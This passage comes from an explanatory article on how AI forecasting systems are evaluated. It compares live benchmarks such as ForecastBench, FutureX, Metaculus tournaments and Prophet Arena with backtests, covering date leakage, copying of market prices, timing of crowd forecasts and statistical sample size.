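| Result | Accept at 0, 30 and 60 days; outcome unseen only at 90 |

The record should also include rejected questions, so that someone who prefers a different margin can select a new set without dating the answers again.

### How the main live tests work

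A live test avoids most of this work because the outcome does not exist yet when the model answers. ForecastBench runs a round every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, give this timetable:

1. Ten days before forecasts are due, the organisers draw 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from datasets such as share prices and counts of protests.
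2. They publish the questions at 00:00 UTC on the due date.
3. Teams submit their forecasts by 23:59:59 UTC the same day.
4. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later and start scoring them after 14 days.
5. After 50 days, the system joins the main leaderboard.

A preliminary leaderboard gives results sooner. A system appears there once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it submits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

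The original paper, *ForecastBench*, explains that the ten days leave time to survey human forecasters on the same questions, and that the short window for AI teams makes the test harder to game. In that design, each dataset question asks for forecasts at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years.

*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark for agents that search for information themselves. It releases questions weekly and takes submissions on Wednesdays (*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, 2026). The questions have four levels of difficulty, which count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score. The top level has open-ended questions about volatile quantities, where a few hours of extra news are likely to help most. Teams that entered in September 2026 received their results about two weeks later (*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric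 Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, 2026).

Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots and has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Its review of the results, *AI forecasting in 2026*, reports four quarterly comparisons between a team of the best bots and a team of professionals. Negative scores mean the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% interval |
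|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

Professional forecasters still led individual bots in May 2026, but on ForecastBench several systems were statistically indistinguishable from top human forecasters by July. The two tests use different questions and different people, and ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024.

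Another live test, Prophet Arena, takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi, according to the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*. It also limits all models to the same news sources, so differences in search do not affect the comparison.

### Dating errors that remain in live tests

An open question on a forecasting platform may already have a public answer. In the earlier ceasefire example, the news came out on Monday morning, but the market did not resolve until Saturday. If a live test accepts forecasts on Wednesday, an agent with web search can follow the rules and still answer 0.99 by reading the news instead of forecasting.

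ForecastBench's timetable allows this, because an event can happen in the ten days between the draw and the due date. The submission window adds as much as a day, so a team that submits at 23:00 UTC can use 22 more hours of news than one that submits at 01:00.

The remedy is the same interval rule, with the time of the forecast in place of the model's cutoff:

latest possible time of the forecast < earliest possible first public report

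The evaluator can apply this check only once the date of the first report is known. To keep the comparison fair, they should score every system on the same questions, those whose answers became public after the last system submitted its forecasts.

Metaculus's review reports that some bots repeatedly mistook open questions for resolved ones and submitted near-certain forecasts. The organisers cannot correct this by removing questions, because it is a forecasting error.

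A test is also no longer live once its deadline has passed. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* excludes three models from its ForecastBench results because they would have answered after the deadline, when their search tools could have returned the outcomes. ForecastBench does not accept late forecasts.

Dataset questions also carry the risk that a revised statistic will change an answer after the first scoring, because in the original design the organisers score them against the latest available data.

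### Matching the crowd's clock to the model's

Live tests often compare a model with a crowd forecast made at a different time. ForecastBench supplies a market price from the day the questions are drawn, but its main leaderboard uses the price on the due date, ten days later, to measure each question's difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The earlier price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later one 0.0767.

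A system that copies the supplied price therefore appears to do 0.0076 worse than the market. A system that looks up and copies the current price gains the same amount without any forecasting skill. The difference is almost a third of the gap between the general public and top forecasters.

The date of the market price also changes how many systems appear to beat the market. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 69 score better than the price supplied in the question set, but only 34 of those also score better than the due-date price from ten days later.

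Copying happens in practice. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

A gap of a few hours between a model's forecast and the market price it is compared with can matter as much as a gap of days. If news breaks at noon, a model that answers at 20:00 may beat the price from the previous midnight but lose to the 20:00 price. Evaluators should save the price at the moment the model answers. If they have only daily prices, they can score the last price before the forecast and the first one after it, and claim that the model beat the market only if it beats both.

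Human forecasts are harder to match because they are expensive to collect. ForecastBench's top forecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and current models have answered none of the same questions. The organisers compare the two groups by adjusting for question difficulty, but acknowledge that this becomes less reliable over time. They planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

### When to use which

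| | Live test | Backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | About ten days for ForecastBench's first results and 50 for its main leaderboard; about two weeks for FutureX | Only the time to run the models |
| Sample size | Many questions per round, but the long-term ones stay open for years | As many settled questions as pass the date check |
| Main extra cost | Waiting, and paying people to forecast at the same time | Dating the answers and building an archive |
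| Repeatability | A new model cannot enter a past round | Anyone with the archive can rerun it, until newer models have learned the answers |

Running the model also costs money in both kinds of test. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the 15 best bots cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, one ForecastBench round would cost $700. Testing ten versions of a system costs ten times as much either way, but only a backtest lets a developer see one result before designing the next version.

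Alur and colleagues tested their forecasting system both ways, with opposite results:

| Test | Questions | System's Brier score | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 1,610 | 0.1258 | 0.1106 |
| Live test | 64 | 0.1002 | 0.1111 |

Sixty-four questions are too few to distinguish the system from the market, so the live result does not refute the backtest. Suppose the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. The average difference over 64 questions then has a standard error of about 0.019, which is larger than the system's lead of 0.011. Reliably detecting a lead of 0.011 would take about 1,500 unrelated questions.

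The live sample was small because the researchers asked questions over seven nights in August 2025 and counted only markets that had closed by 26 August. Another 1,750 forecasts were on markets that were still open. The researchers could score these only against the market price, and that comparison cannot show whether a system is better than the market.

The backtest has weaknesses too. Its 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each used at five as-of dates, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,610 unrelated questions would. The researchers also spaced the dates up to each market's actual resolution rather than its scheduled close, so a forecaster can infer something about the answer from the dates.

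Live tests are particularly slow for long-term questions. Of the 90 market questions that ForecastBench's human forecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the resolved questions are mostly short-term. The company has an interest in this criticism because it sells human forecasts, but the figures support the point. A backtest can include a two-year question today if the model's knowledge ends early enough, which rules out the newest models.

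Chai and colleagues note that a backtest with a frozen archive also keeps the agent from using the live web and restricts its tools. The result may therefore understate how well the agent could forecast with unrestricted search.

Backtests are therefore most useful during development, when someone needs to compare many versions quickly and a small bias common to all of them does little harm. In an example from Metaculus's review, Foresight-32B, a model trained on past questions, scored 0.179 on a set of Metaculus questions held back for testing, compared with 0.211 for a larger model without that training. It later ranked first in the sports section of Prophet Arena. But the review found that bot makers who do not backtest have stayed competitive, so the practical advantage of backtesting is unproven.

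The case for a live test is much stronger when the claim is that an AI system matches top human forecasters. A leak too small for any audit to find could decide such a close comparison, and Metaculus does not accept backtests as proof of such a claim. The live test needs enough resolved questions, human forecasts made in the same hours as the system's, and a check that no answer was already public.

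Evaluators can also reuse a live test as a backtest by saving every page the agents retrieve and recording the time of each forecast. A later model can then answer the same questions from the saved pages, if its own knowledge passes the date check.
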